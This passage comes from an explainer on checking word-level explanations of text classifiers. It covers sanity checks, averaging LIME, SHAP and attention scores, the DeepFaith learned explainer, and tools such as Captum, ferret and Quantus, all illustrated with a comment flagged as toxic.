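| 10 | Known failures that may apply | Broken text in LIME's copies, and words that depend on each other |

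The sanity check in item 8 replaces the model's weights with random numbers. If the explanation barely changes, it does not reflect what the model learned. Guided backpropagation failed this check on images. Sarpong and Commey list no published result for LIME or KernelSHAP. These two methods depend only on the classifier's outputs, so their scores should change whenever random weights substantially change those outputs.

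Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It covers the details needed to reproduce a score, but has no item for edits planned in advance or for conflicting results. A report on the flagged comment should add both, including the high attention weight on "town" and the 0.81 obtained after replacing it. If a report leaves out a conflict because an edit has settled it, the methods will appear to agree more often than they do.

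### Averaging several explanations

Another way to handle conflicting explanations is to merge them into one score per word. Merging is easiest to justify for repeated runs of the same method, because every run estimates the same quantity and averaging reduces only the noise. If independent errors give a LIME coefficient a standard deviation of 0.01 in one run, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 0.003.

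Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, extend the idea to different methods. They rescale each method's scores to sum to 1 and take the average. Their argument assumes that a true explanation exists and measures each method's error as its squared distance from it. Then

average error of the methods = error of the averaged explanation + average squared distance of the methods from their average

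The last term cannot be negative, so the averaged explanation is at least as good as the methods are on average, but it can be worse than the best of them. If the true score for a word is 0.68 and two methods give 0.68 and 0.18, their average is 0.43. The average's squared error is 0.0625, half the methods' mean squared error of 0.125, but the first method had no error.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) prove a similar bound in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* and conclude that averaging does better than using one explanation method alone. The bound supports this conclusion only for a user who would otherwise pick a method at random.

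Bhatt and colleagues also give an example where averaging makes an explanation harder to read. One method gives two features scores of −1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Each explanation singles out one feature, but the average, −0.5 and 0.5, gives both features scores of equal size. They therefore propose procedures that move towards the average only while the explanation stays concentrated on few features.

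*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that some predictions have more than one correct explanation, depending on what the explanation should describe. For the review with "superb" and "moving", Shapley values split the credit equally between the two words, while a search for the smallest sufficient set of words returns either word alone. Averaging the two results would give neither the Shapley values nor a smallest sufficient set.

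Averaging the scores would hide the methods' disagreement about the flagged comment. Suppose that, after rescaling, LIME and integrated gradients each give "gay" 0.60 and "town" 0.05, while attention gives "gay" 0.10 and "town" 0.35. The averages are 0.43 for "gay" and 0.15 for "town". "Town" looks moderately important, although replacing it changed the output by only 0.01, and the reader cannot see that only attention scored it highly. In the altered case, the average would still put "gay" first, because averaging cannot remove an error that most of the methods share.

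Rieger and Hansen also tested a version that divides each average by the standard deviation between methods plus a constant, which lowers the scores of features on which the methods disagree. With a constant of 0.02, "gay" would score 1.7, while a word that all three methods scored at 0.05 would score 2.5. Rieger and Hansen used a much larger constant, ten times the average standard deviation, which prevents such results but also makes the correction small.

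Rieger and Hansen tested images but not text. They removed the highest-scoring regions of photographs and measured the change in five networks' outputs. On one network, the average scored 81.1 and the best single method 77.8, but on another they tied at 80.9. The corrected version scored at most 0.5 higher than the plain average. They compared the average with LIME but did not include LIME in it. They also report that averages are harder to manipulate, since a change to the image that fools one method often does not fool the others.

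### Learning to explain from other methods

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a separate network to produce explanations, and they test it on text. They first explain many inputs with several existing methods, then remove near-duplicate explanations and any that score badly on at least one of ten faithfulness measures. The network is trained to imitate the rest. Later in training, it learns mainly to give words scores that match how much the classifier's output changes when those words are removed.

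The table gives average ranks over the ten measures, where 1 is the best of nine methods. Occlusion is another name for leave-one-out.

| Method | IMDb, LSTM | IMDb, transformer | AG News, LSTM | AG News, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Occlusion | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| LIME | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

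DeepFaith ranked first on the film reviews and tied with occlusion on the news articles. Its lead over LIME means little, because Guo and colleagues gave LIME only ten samples per text instead of the usual 5,000. DeepFaith also had an advantage over every other method, because they used the same ten measures to select its training examples and to score the results.

DeepFaith's main benefit is speed. On the AG News transformer, it took 0.4 milliseconds per text, compared with 26 for occlusion and 112 for LIME with ten samples. These figures exclude the time needed to produce the training explanations and train the network, so the method makes sense only for someone who needs a very large number of explanations.

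A separately trained explainer that scores words between 0 and 1 is a poor fit for the flagged comment, because its scores cannot show whether a word counts for or against "toxic". It also explains a text without running the classifier, so after an update to the classifier it would keep describing the old version until someone retrained it. Occlusion needs only eight extra runs of the classifier for this comment, and each measures an actual change in the classifier's output.

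### Software

Several programs can run parts of this check. Captum is a library for PyTorch models that includes LIME, SHAP and many gradient methods, and Guo and colleagues used it for their comparisons. The Python package ferret runs several explanation methods on transformer classifiers and scores them with measures such as comprehensiveness. Google's Learning Interpretability Tool lets a user edit a text in a browser and compare the outputs and word scores. All three depend on other libraries that change often, so it is worth checking first that the latest release works with the classifier. Sarpong and Commey recommend a separate toolkit, Quantus, for the faithfulness and stability measures in their checklist.

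*XAI Forensics* (version 0.1.0) is a newer and much smaller tool for English sentiment classifiers. It runs LIME with 300 samples, deletes each word in turn, and compares the predictions of two classifiers. On a free server, a 50-word text took a median of 8.3 seconds for LIME and 4.2 seconds for the deletions.

Its developer tested it on 30 texts with five seeds each. LIME's lists of top words overlapped by 0.81 on average (shared words divided by all distinct words across the lists being compared). In 89.3% of cases, deleting a word moved the output in the direction LIME had indicated. Overlap was lowest for confident predictions, but the project page gives it as 0.46 in one place and 0.67 in another, so neither figure is reliable.

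The tool also fixes LIME's random seed, so rerunning the same text gives the same explanation even if another seed would have changed it. A user has to change the seed to see whether the explanation is stable. Comparing the classifiers does not replace this check, because two classifiers can disagree about a text even when the explanation of each is correct.
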